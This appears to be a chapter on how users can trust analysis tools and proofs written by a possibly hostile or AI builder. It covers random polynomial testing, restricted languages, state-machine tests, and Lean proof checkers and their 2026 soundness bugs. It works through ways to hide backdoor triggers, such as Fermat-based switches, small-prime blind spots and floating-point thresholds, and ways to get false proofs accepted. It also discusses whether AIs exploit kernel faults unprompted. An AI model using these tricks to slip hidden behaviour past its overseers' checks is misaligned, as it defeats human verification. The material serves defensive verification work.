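The verifier tracks ranges of values. Suppose it has determined that a number lies between 5 and 15 and reaches the instruction "if the number is greater than 10, jump". It follows the jump with the range 11 to 15 and the other path with the range 5 to 10. If both paths use memory safely, it accepts the program.

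This is why the verifier accepts an ordinary "if". It checks that both branches are safe to run but has no information about which answers are right. In the dishonest linear tool, one branch returns the scores in order and the other returns them with two swapped, and both are safe. The Linux kernel documentation includes a program that acts only on network traffic to port 53 or from port 9, because a traffic filter has to make such distinctions. The verifier would also accept a comparison with one chosen 64-bit number. Another example in the documentation branches on a random number, so eBPF may not close the environment gap either, depending on which functions the kernel offers to each type of program.

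Total languages, in which every program ends, provide the same guarantee by design. Dhall, a language for configuration files, has no general loops or recursion (functions that call themselves). *BeePL* (2025) presents a language for kernel extensions that guarantees termination through restricted loops and a type system that tracks what each function may do. The guarantee alone doesn't set a useful time limit, because even a short program in a total language can run longer than anyone could wait.

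Dhall is most useful here for a tool's settings. A builder can write thresholds and filtering rules using functions and abbreviations, and the user can have Dhall evaluate them to a plain list of values. If the settings take no input, that list contains no conditions. But Dhall has "if" and a test for whether a number is zero, so a Dhall function that receives weights can contain a hidden condition.

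These guarantees also depend on the checker, and checkers have bugs too. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a fault that affected Linux for more than three years. The verifier keeps several descriptions of each number, such as its range and its individual bits, and could fail to detect when they contradicted each other. It would then keep analyzing a path that no run could take, and sometimes reject a valid program as a result. In one case this cut off the network connections of a whole cluster of computers. Vishwanathan and colleagues fixed the fault with a check that adds about 1.5 percent to the verifier's work.

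Wrongly accepting a program is worse for security. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in a related component, which lets a program supply a proof of its safety when the verifier cannot establish it alone. Some of the bugs would have let an attacker get an unsafe program accepted.

### Programs that can only add and multiply

A language must have no branches at all to exclude conditions on the weights. A tool that can only add, subtract and multiply its inputs and fixed numbers always computes a polynomial, such as 3w₁x₁ − w₂². The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so this example has degree 2. The right score wᵢxᵢ also has degree 2, because weights and inputs both count as variables.

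The idea of testing such programs on random numbers goes back to DeMillo and Lipton's *A probabilistic remark on algebraic program testing* (1978). Richard Zippel and Jacob Schwartz published closely related results over the next two years, and the standard bound now carries their names. Take a polynomial P of degree d that is not zero everywhere, and draw a value for each variable independently from a finite set S, with all values equally likely. The Schwartz–Zippel bound is

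Pr[P = 0] ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in S.

With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than d points. For more variables, the proof removes one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of x₁ that appears in P, and let Q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies x₁ᵏ. Q has degree at most d − k, so by the same result for fewer variables, it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If Q is not zero at the values chosen for the other variables, substituting those values into P leaves a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, which is zero with probability at most k/|S|. Adding the two bounds shows that P is zero with probability at most d/|S|.

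Subtracting the right score from the tool's score gives another polynomial of degree at most 2. By the bound, when each variable has 1,000 possible values, this difference is either zero everywhere or zero on at most 2 of every 1,000 inputs. So a tool that is wrong on even one input is wrong on at least 99.8 percent of them, and it can't contain a hidden condition that changes the score only on rare inputs.

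### The linear tool in three tests per relation

A tester who doesn't know the correct scores can apply the same bound to metamorphic relations. If sᵢ is the tool's score for feature i, the sum relation requires s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), a polynomial of degree at most 2, to be zero. Locality requires sᵢ to stay the same when the tester redraws the weights and inputs of all other features, so the difference between the two values of sᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most 2 that should be zero. The zero-weight relation requires sᵢ to be zero when wᵢ is zero.

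If the tester draws every variable from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 (except a weight that has to be zero), a single test misses a violation of one of these identities with probability at most 2/1,000. Three independent tests all miss it with probability at most 0.002³, or 8 in a billion.

For example, a builder working within the language could add w₁w₂ to the first score and subtract it from the second. With w = (3, 1, 2) and x = (2, 1, 2), the tool returns (9, −2, 4). The total is still 11, and a feature with zero weight still scores zero. But when the tester picks a new w₂, the first score changes unless the new value equals the old one, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

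Locality, the sum rule and the zero-weight rule together still leave wᵢxᵢ as the only possible score for feature i. So a tool with any wrong score violates at least one identity, and the chance that it passes every test is at most 8 in a billion. With three features there are seven identities, one for the sum and three each for locality and zero weight. Testing each identity three times takes 30 runs, because each locality test needs two. If the tool were written in an unrestricted language and had a trigger that compares a 64-bit number, testers would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ runs.

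The testers have to draw their numbers after the builder hands over the tool. Otherwise, a builder who knew that one test would use w₁ = 412 could multiply an error by w₁ − 412, which is zero in that test, and pass it. As long as the numbers are fresh, it does not matter how the builder chose the error. Unlike the relearning defense in the backdoor game, a polynomial identity holds on every input, including any that the builder had in mind.

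If the linear tool cannot branch, its testers do not need locality. By the zero-weight rule, wᵢ must be a factor of every term in sᵢ. By the scaling rule, doubling all the weights doubles the score, so each term contains exactly one weight. The score is therefore wᵢ times a polynomial in the inputs alone, and the sum rule can hold for all weights only if that polynomial is xᵢ. The dishonest tool satisfied these three rules on every input only because it could compare weights and choose between two formulas.

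This does not close the relation gap for models in general. Suppose a model's output is wx₁x₂, the product of one weight and two inputs, and its users want each feature to get half. A tool could return wx₁x₂/2 + w(x₁ − x₂) for the first feature and wx₁x₂/2 − w(x₁ − x₂) for the second. These scores satisfy the sum, order, scaling and zero-weight rules, so random tests of those rules will never find anything wrong. Users would have to add a rule that requires the equal split.

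### A trigger made of multiplications

Banning "if" is not enough. Many programs use arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. In this arithmetic the polynomial

1 − (x − a)ᵖ⁻¹

equals 1 when x = a and 0 for every other x, because any number that is not a multiple of p leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power p − 1 (Fermat's little theorem). With p = 7 and a = 3, for example, the input 5 gives 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the result is 0. The input 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1.

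A builder can use this as a switch without writing a comparison or a branch. Let t = 1 − (w₁ − 3w₂)ᵖ⁻¹, which is 1 when the first weight is three times the second and 0 otherwise. The tool adds t(w₃x₃ − w₁x₁) to the first score and subtracts it from the third. With w = (3, 1, 2), t is 1 and the tool returns the swapped scores (4, 1, 6). When t is 0, it returns the right scores.

A program that hides a condition can also be short. If p is 2⁶¹ − 1, a program can compute the power p − 1 by repeated squaring, using about 120 multiplications in a loop of a few lines. A random test would meet the condition about once in 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tries. The Schwartz–Zippel bound still holds but is useless here, because the polynomial's degree is larger than the number of available values.

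The language therefore has to limit the degree. A checker can enforce the limit in a single pass through the code. It gives each fixed number degree 0 and each input variable degree 1. A sum gets the larger of its two degrees, and a product gets the two added together. The calculated degree is never too low, though it can be too high if terms cancel. For the linear tool, the checker would reject anything above 2. A simpler rule is to forbid any multiplication that uses the result of another. Both rules require every loop to repeat a fixed number of times, so that the checker can count every multiplication.

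Rounding is another way around the ban. Computers usually store decimals as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the standard 64-bit format, (x + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³ equals 0 for any x from 0 to 1 and 2 for any x above 1 and below 3, so one addition and one subtraction create a threshold. In exact arithmetic the same expression equals x, so a builder could add a payload that vanishes in an exact test and appears when the tool runs on floating-point numbers. Users can avoid this by running the tool in the same exact arithmetic they tested it in, with whole numbers or fractions, if they can accept the loss of speed.

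### Random tests for neural network programs

Real neural networks need more than addition and multiplication. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2024) extends random testing to a language that covers many of their main components. The program searches for faster ways to run a given calculation on graphics processors. It considers a huge number of candidates and must check that each one it keeps computes the same thing as the original. The original therefore serves as the test oracle, and a slow but trusted version of an analysis tool could do the same.

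Mirage's test applies to programs with three kinds of operation:

- multilinear operations, such as matrix multiplication, whose result is proportional to each input when the others stay fixed;
- division;
- exponentiation, which may occur at most once on any path from an input to an output.

Every number such a program produces is a sum of terms, where each term is a ratio of two polynomials multiplied by e raised to another such ratio. The difference between two programs' outputs has the same form, so checking whether the programs are equivalent again means checking whether an expression is zero everywhere.

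Wu and colleagues answer it by running both programs on random inputs in modular arithmetic, which has no rounding error. Exponentials need two primes, p and q, where q divides p − 1. The test calculates everything inside an exponent modulo q and everything else modulo p. In place of e it uses a random number ω whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. Powers of ω repeat every q steps, so the exponent's value modulo q is enough to calculate the power.

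Two equivalent programs always pass the test. If the programs are not equivalent and their difference has k terms, they pass a single test with probability at most about 1 − 1/k. This bound is much weaker than the one for polynomials, but testers can repeat the test. The number of tests needed to bring the error below δ grows in proportion to k · ln(1/δ). For k = 10, ignoring the smaller terms in the bound, about 180 tests bring the chance of missing the difference below 8 in a billion. Three tests were enough for polynomials of degree 2.

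The guarantee requires dk⁴ to be less than q, where d is the highest degree of the polynomials involved. Mirage's own tests do not generally meet this condition. For speed, Mirage runs a single test with p = 227 and q = 113. With that q, the theorem could cover differences of at most three terms. Wu and colleagues say that they have not seen a wrong program pass, and they plan a final check with the full guarantee for the best program found.

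That is reasonable when the candidates come from an automatic search, because nobody is trying to hide anything in them. A hostile builder could exploit a small prime such as 227. Modulo 227, x²²⁷ equals x for every whole number x, so a test modulo 227 alone would never detect an added multiple of x²²⁷ − x. In ordinary arithmetic that expression is far from zero for almost every x, and a program can compute it with about a dozen operations. Users who distrust the builder need large primes as well as a limit on degree.

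Mirage's random test also cannot handle ReLU, a very common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is a simple conditional, and a single use of it makes the argument about polynomials fail. For programs outside the restricted language, Wu and colleagues built a separate checker based on an automated theorem prover, which requires people to describe the mathematical properties of each operation.

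### Comparisons, thresholds and sorting

Analysis tools need comparisons, as ReLU does. A tool that lists the five most important features has to sort their scores, and one that ignores small effects needs a threshold. The filtering rules in the improved Jacobian lens are conditions too. A language without comparisons would exclude all of these.

Users can often keep most of the tool in the strict language by splitting it into two parts. The first part only adds and multiplies, and returns the score of every feature. The second part sorts and filters those scores in a few lines of ordinary code. Random tests can establish that the first part is right on every input, so reviewers can spend all their time on the second. Better still, users can write the second part themselves, since sorting a list takes one call to a standard library.

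If the builder writes the second part, users should limit what it can access. A sorting step that receives only the scores cannot contain a condition on the weights. It can still contain a trigger based on the scores, such as the largest being exactly 1.5 times the second largest, as with 6 and 4. A language like Joe-E can enforce the limit because the second part can access only what its caller passes to it.

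When a calculation has to include comparisons, testers can still use the bound if there are only a few. Once the result of every comparison is fixed, the rest of the program is a polynomial again. A program with five comparisons has at most 2⁵ = 32 paths. Testers can force the program down each path whatever the input and test the arithmetic there on random numbers, so they don't need to find an input that meets the trigger. On the path where the dishonest tool swaps two scores, a locality test fails almost at once.

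Forced testing works only if every path should satisfy the same relations. A path that drops small scores breaks the sum rule for a legitimate reason, and someone has to decide that this is acceptable. The number of paths also grows quickly. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a tool that sorts them mid-calculation has at least that many paths.

### Complete tests for machines with few states

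Some of the remaining logic makes decisions in sequence. For example, a monitor might read a model's scores one after another and raise a flag whenever two in a row exceed a threshold. It only needs to store whether the last score exceeded the threshold, which makes it a finite-state machine with two states.

Tsun Chow showed in 1978 how to build a complete set of tests for these machines. The tester needs a correct description of the machine, a way to reset the real machine, and an upper limit on its number of states. Any machine within that limit that passes all the tests behaves exactly as described on input sequences of any length. The number of states limits how rare an error can be, as the degree does for a polynomial.

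The method tries every transition in the description and checks which state the machine reaches each time. With H for a high score and L for a low one, the empty sequence, L, H, HL and HH together reach both of the monitor's states and take every transition. Adding an H to each sequence shows which state it reached, because the monitor flags that H only if the score before it was also high. These five tests are complete if the real monitor has no more than two states.

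A dishonest monitor would have more. It might stop raising flags after a secret sequence of highs and lows, and it would need roughly one extra state for each step of the sequence in order to keep track of its progress. To cover extra states, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to that many inputs before the final H:

| Extra states allowed | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
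| 3 | 75 |
| 10 | 10,235 |
| 20 | about 10.5 million |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

A computer can easily run ten million tests of this length, so the method can exclude secret sequences of up to about 20 steps, but not one of 64 steps. In ordinary code, a single 64-bit counter gives a program 2⁶⁴ possible states, so the language has to keep the number of states small, for example by allowing the monitor only one variable with four possible values. Chow's method also needs a description of what the machine should do. Users can write that description in a minute for a rule about two high scores in a row, but for a set of filtering rules that its makers adjust by trial and error, there may be no correct description to test against.

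## Small trusted proof checkers

A restricted language suits tools that mostly add and multiply. For more complicated tools, users can let the builder write any code, provided that it also supplies a formal proof of the claim they care about. They run the proof through a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so they don't have to trust the builder or understand the proof.

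This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Take the earlier argument that the locality, sum and zero-weight relations leave wᵢxᵢ as the only possible scores for the linear model. With two features and fixed inputs, let s₁(w₁, w₂) and s₂(w₁, w₂) be the scores. Written out as a formal proof for feature 1, the argument has five lines:

1. s₂(w₁, 0) = 0, by the zero-weight relation.
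2. s₁(w₁, 0) + s₂(w₁, 0) = w₁x₁, by the sum relation with w₂ = 0.
3. s₁(w₁, 0) = w₁x₁, by subtracting line 1 from line 2.
4. s₁(w₁, w₂) = s₁(w₁, 0), by locality.
5. s₁(w₁, w₂) = w₁x₁, by lines 3 and 4.

A checker goes through the lines in order. Lines 1, 2 and 4 must be instances of the assumptions, and lines 3 and 5 must follow by a permitted rule from the lines they cite. The builder may have made a billion failed attempts before finding these lines, but the checker processes only the finished proof. If the builder had written w₂x₂ in line 5, the checker would reject the proof there.

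A proof can run to millions of lines without needing any new rules. A complete checker for Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write formal proofs, takes thousands of lines of code. At the Pvote reviewers' pace of 12 minutes per line, reading a 5,000-line checker would take 1,000 hours. That would be far too long for a single analysis tool, but the same checker works for every proof, so its many users can share the effort.

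### Two ways to protect the rules

Robin Milner's LCF system introduced one design in the 1970s. Its rules of inference are functions in ML, a programming language that Milner created for the purpose. A theorem is a value of a special type, and ML lets only those functions create values of that type. The function for line 5, for example, takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. If the middle terms differ, it reports an error. Other code can call the functions in any order but can't create theorems without them, so a faulty search program might waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

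An LCF system can discard the proof once it has the theorem. Other systems store the whole proof so that a separate program can check it later on another computer. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, written for students, says stored proofs have practical advantages because people can print, keep and recheck them. It also warns that a mistake in a basic rule can make either design unsound.

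Lawrence Paulson, who created the Isabelle proof assistant, thinks stored proofs are a burden. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares them to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. They take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, the part that applies the rules. Paulson also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to have large kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated data types, while systems in the LCF tradition construct such types outside the kernel from a few simple axioms. This is tedious, but it leaves less to trust because a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction.

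Paulson's point about kernel size is strong, as Lean's troubles in 2026 show. But the case for stored proofs is stronger when the builder may be hostile, because a stored proof is a file that the checker only reads. In an LCF system, the proof is usually a program that the user runs alongside the kernel, relying on the programming language to keep the two apart.

### From Lean source to an exported proof

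A Lean user states a theorem and proves it, usually with tactics, small programs that each search for part of a proof. Lean runs the tactics and assembles their results into a proof term, which is a proof with every step spelled out. The kernel checks the term, and Lean stores it in a compiled file. Another program can export the stored proof as plain data for other checkers to read.

The kernel does not rely on the tactics, so an accidental fault in one of them cannot make a false theorem pass. Deliberate attacks are another matter. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

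| Check | What it adds | What a hostile author could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem | Rely on an unproved statement in an imported file |
| List of axioms | Reveals unproved statements and added assumptions | Insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| Replay of the compiled files | Sends every stored proof through the kernel again | Forge the files, attack the computer during the build or change what the statement means |
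| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, exports it and compares its statement with the user's own | Exploit a fault in the kernel, the isolation or comparator itself |

The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator whenever a proof may be malicious. It also stresses that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended.

### Seventeen million unread lines

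On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At 12 minutes per line, one person would need about 1,700 years of full-time work to read it.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies four criteria taken from a blog post that had appeared eight days before the proof, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

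1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid.

People had to judge only the first by reading. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines of code. In words, if the Riemann zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has a longer definition elsewhere in Mathlib, but experts in Lean and number theory had vetted both definitions before the proof existed.

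Programs did the rest. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published these results on the day of the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte |
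| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| Check the export with nanoda, an independent checker | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads |
| Check the export with con-leche, a checker with its own proof of soundness | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| Compare the statements with an independent copy | All five main theorems match |
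| Check every module with lean4lean, another checker | All accepted, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |

Lean's own kernel was still checking the export when Sutherland posted these results, but had accepted it by the time of the joint statement. By then, dozens of people had also compiled the code and obtained the same export.

An AI wrote the proof, and Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Someone who distrusted Anthropic's models might worry that the results of the checks were falsely reported. Sutherland therefore published the exported proof with a digital fingerprint, so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat the main check without an AI.

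### A statement the author cannot touch

Proving the wrong statement is an easy way to pass a proof checker. Xena gives an example of a few lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would be harmless, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

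A hostile author can also leave the visible statement alone and change what its symbols mean. *A better Lean checker*, a forum post (Rute, 2025), shows how an author can tell Lean to read "+" as multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel accepts the proof, which is valid because 1 times 0 is 0. The list of axioms doesn't reveal the change, and Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. A reviewer would be unlikely to find such a line by reading through a library of 175,187 modules.

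To prevent this, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves. In exported form, a statement specifies which definition each symbol refers to, so a "+" that means multiplication doesn't match one that means addition. The byte-for-byte comparison of the Mathlib files matters because, if the author could supply an altered Mathlib, both statements might use the same wrong definition.

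This method works best when the statement is short. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These would take 1,120 hours to read at the Pvote pace, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for accidental errors, because a mistake in a definition will often make a theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is much weaker evidence if the builder could have chosen the definitions to suit it.

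Sometimes the code that comes with a paper does not even attempt to prove its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena found about 38 whose code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but readers could easily have assumed so if they knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code. People who use a proof about an analysis tool can make the same mistake, so they should write the statement to be proved themselves.

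### Checking a file that cannot run

Lean code can do anything other programs can, including delete files, and some of it runs while Lean builds the proof. So when Anthropic asked Xena's author for an opinion on an earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, the author tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

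A hostile author has more to gain from interfering with the kernel than from destroying files. If the author's code runs in the same process as the kernel, it shares the kernel's memory and may be able to change the result of the check. An exported proof avoids this because it contains no instructions to execute. The Riemann hypothesis export is a 61.6-gigabyte list of definitions, theorems and proofs. A checker reads each entry and accepts or rejects it. Sutherland published the export, so users can check the theorem without running Alpöge's code.

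The check marks in Lean's editor are not enough to show that a proof is valid. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof. The fault was in a text-handling function outside the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A clean build in that version would therefore have been weak evidence that a proof was valid if its author were hostile. nanoda, which is written in Rust, does not depend on that function.

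### False theorems that the kernel accepted

All of this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A single exception breaks this guarantee, because anything follows from a contradiction. An author who can get one contradiction accepted can prove any statement, including that a dishonest analysis tool is correct.

Researchers found several such faults in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin discovered one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July, an attacker could exploit it only with code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways, and the fault did not affect people who used comparator.

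Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted the disproof.

The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated faults. The kernel omitted one check on a complicated kind of data type, while nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Kiran Gopinathan traced the kernel fault on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Unlike Hulin's, this fault survived export, so the Lean Language Reference warned in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) that comparator had not protected its users.

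nanoda's developer had already repaired its fault about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the disproof passed only because the copy was out of date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. For users, the lesson is to update every checker before relying on it.

A wider search found more faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five of these fixed definite soundness problems, including the two from July, but only two of the five could affect people who used comparator. Exporting the proof would have stopped attacks using the other three, even if nobody had known about the faults. By September, AI systems instructed to attack the kernel had found three more soundness problems, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

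### Would an AI exploit such a fault unasked?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like the Collatz disproof. An Openwall security notice (2026) quotes his reaction: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, is less worried about what AI agents do on their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The apparent counterexamples were publicity stunts in which a person made the agent look sneaky.

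These two assessments are compatible, since de Moura is talking about ability and Breitner about inclination. Breitner's observation is reassuring about ordinary use in 2026, though it would not include exploits that nobody noticed. It does little to reassure users who suspect that a builder wants to deceive them. Those users have to plan for what the builder can do, and by the summer of 2026 models could find faults that Lean's developers had missed.

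### Thirty-six checkers with some of the same faults

Users can protect themselves by running several checkers and accepting a proof only if all of them do. Suppose a hostile author has a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable fault in any given checker. If the faults are independent, the chance that the author can get a false proof past all four of a user's checkers is at most 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. It may be lower, because the author also has to fit all four exploits into a single proof.

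Faults in separately written programs are often correlated, like the errors of model reviewers. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, each written by a different person to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, even when they work alone.

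Copying from one checker to another makes shared faults more likely. lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official kernel because its treatment of the relevant data types was translated from the kernel's. Running both on the Collatz disproof would have been no better than running one. If two of the four checkers in the example share all their faults, the author's chance rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

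The Lean Kernel Arena is a public competition that compares proof checkers. In late 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages as varied as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting system. Its test suite contains 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine made 29 such errors in total, an average of about 0.3 per invalid proof, but six of them accepted the same invalid proof, which involves nested data types like those behind the Collatz disproof. Some of the six are variants of one another, but they come from at least four separate projects.

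The entries with faults included experimental programs that nobody would rely on alone, and the best-known checkers did well. The results still suggest choosing checkers that are built differently from each other, rather than just using more of them. Programs that people have tried to break for some time are also preferable, since a new checker may have faults that nobody has looked for.

There is now some evidence against Paulson's doubts about independent checkers. After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one the AI found. Nobody had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, so this is not quite the example Paulson was missing, but an attacker who found one of them would have needed a second fault to get past nanoda.

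### Checkers that come with a proof

Testing and competition can reveal faults in a checker but cannot show that none remain. Carneiro (2024) argues in *Lean4Lean* that soundness faults are rare and usually occur in situations the developer never thought of, so the developer will not have written a test for them. The Lean 3 kernel had no reported soundness faults, but Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster and more convenient, and these introduced faults.

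Carneiro wrote lean4lean in a language that supports proofs about programs, in order to prove that the checker follows the rules of Lean's logic. The checker worked by 2024, taking 20 to 50 percent longer than the official one. The proof was harder, and Carneiro had to downgrade some earlier theorems about Lean's logic to conjectures after finding an error in their proof. When the Collatz disproof appeared, the verification did not yet cover the part of lean4lean that contained the fault. De Moura believes that completing the verification would have exposed the fault. By December 2026, Breitner had heard rumors that an AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

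Breitner first tried making a checker justify each of its steps as it ran, by translating the step into set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and proving it there. This would have guaranteed each accepted proof without a theorem about the checker as a whole, but it was too slow for large libraries.

con-leche, which followed, has a proof that covers every run in advance. The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and each valid proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. A contradiction becomes the empty set. If con-leche ever accepted a proof of a contradiction, that proof would have to be a member of a set with no members, which is impossible. The theorem establishes that everything con-leche accepts has such an interpretation.

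con-leche is itself an AI-written analysis tool, since it examines a proof and reports whether the proof is valid. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. Claude could in principle have planted a trigger that makes con-leche accept a false theorem. The soundness theorem rules this out, however rare the trigger, because it applies to every file that con-leche might read. Users therefore do not have to trust Claude, but they do have to trust several other things:

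- The set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel was right to accept con-leche's soundness proof. A fault in the kernel could in principle have let a false one through, though other checkers can examine the same proof.
- The soundness theorem means what its readers think it means. People have to read this statement as carefully as that of the Riemann hypothesis.
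- The compiler and the supporting software that runs con-leche do not change its behavior.

A second checker, con-ron, reduces the last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same checking procedure. A fault in Lean's compiler or supporting software could still affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler and supporting software are unlikely to contain the same fault. A user who runs both checkers would be fooled only if both sets of software failed on the same proof.

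The soundness theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they did not support one kind of data type that it uses. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind and accepted the proof. For users who distrust a builder, refusing a valid proof is better than accepting an invalid one, because a refusal delays them but a false acceptance could mislead them.

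The verified checker is also fast enough for everyday use. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and that it executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Lean now includes nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command checks a proof with all four and the official kernel.

At some point people have to read a checker themselves, because verifying one checker with another only moves the trust to the second. *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) describes a way to keep that checker very small. Its Level 1 checker accepts only the most basic steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Each of the ten levels above accepts new kinds of step, which make proofs shorter and quicker to check. HOL Light, a small proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a verified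 version called Candle. Paulson recommends it to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

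## Tools that come with a proof of their behavior

con-leche came with a proof about its own code, and users can demand the same of other tools. George Necula, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out in 1997 how to get such a proof from a stranger. In proof-carrying code, as Necula called it, the builder delivers a program together with a proof that it obeys the user's rules. For the linear tool, the exchange would go like this:

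1. The user publishes a policy: the tool may read the n weights and n inputs, write the n scores, and touch nothing else.
2. The builder writes the tool in machine code and marks each loop with a condition that holds on every pass, such as 0 ≤ i for the current position i in the list.
3. A program that both sides have turns the code into a formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
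4. The builder proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
5. The user derives the formula again from the code that arrived, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker accepts it, the user can run the tool without monitoring it.

Suppose the list's positions run from 0 to n − 1 and the loop continues while i < n. The instruction that reads weight i adds a condition to the formula: if 0 ≤ i < n, then position i is in the list. This condition takes one line to prove. If the builder writes i ≤ n by mistake, the condition must also hold at i = n, but position n is outside the list, so no proof exists.

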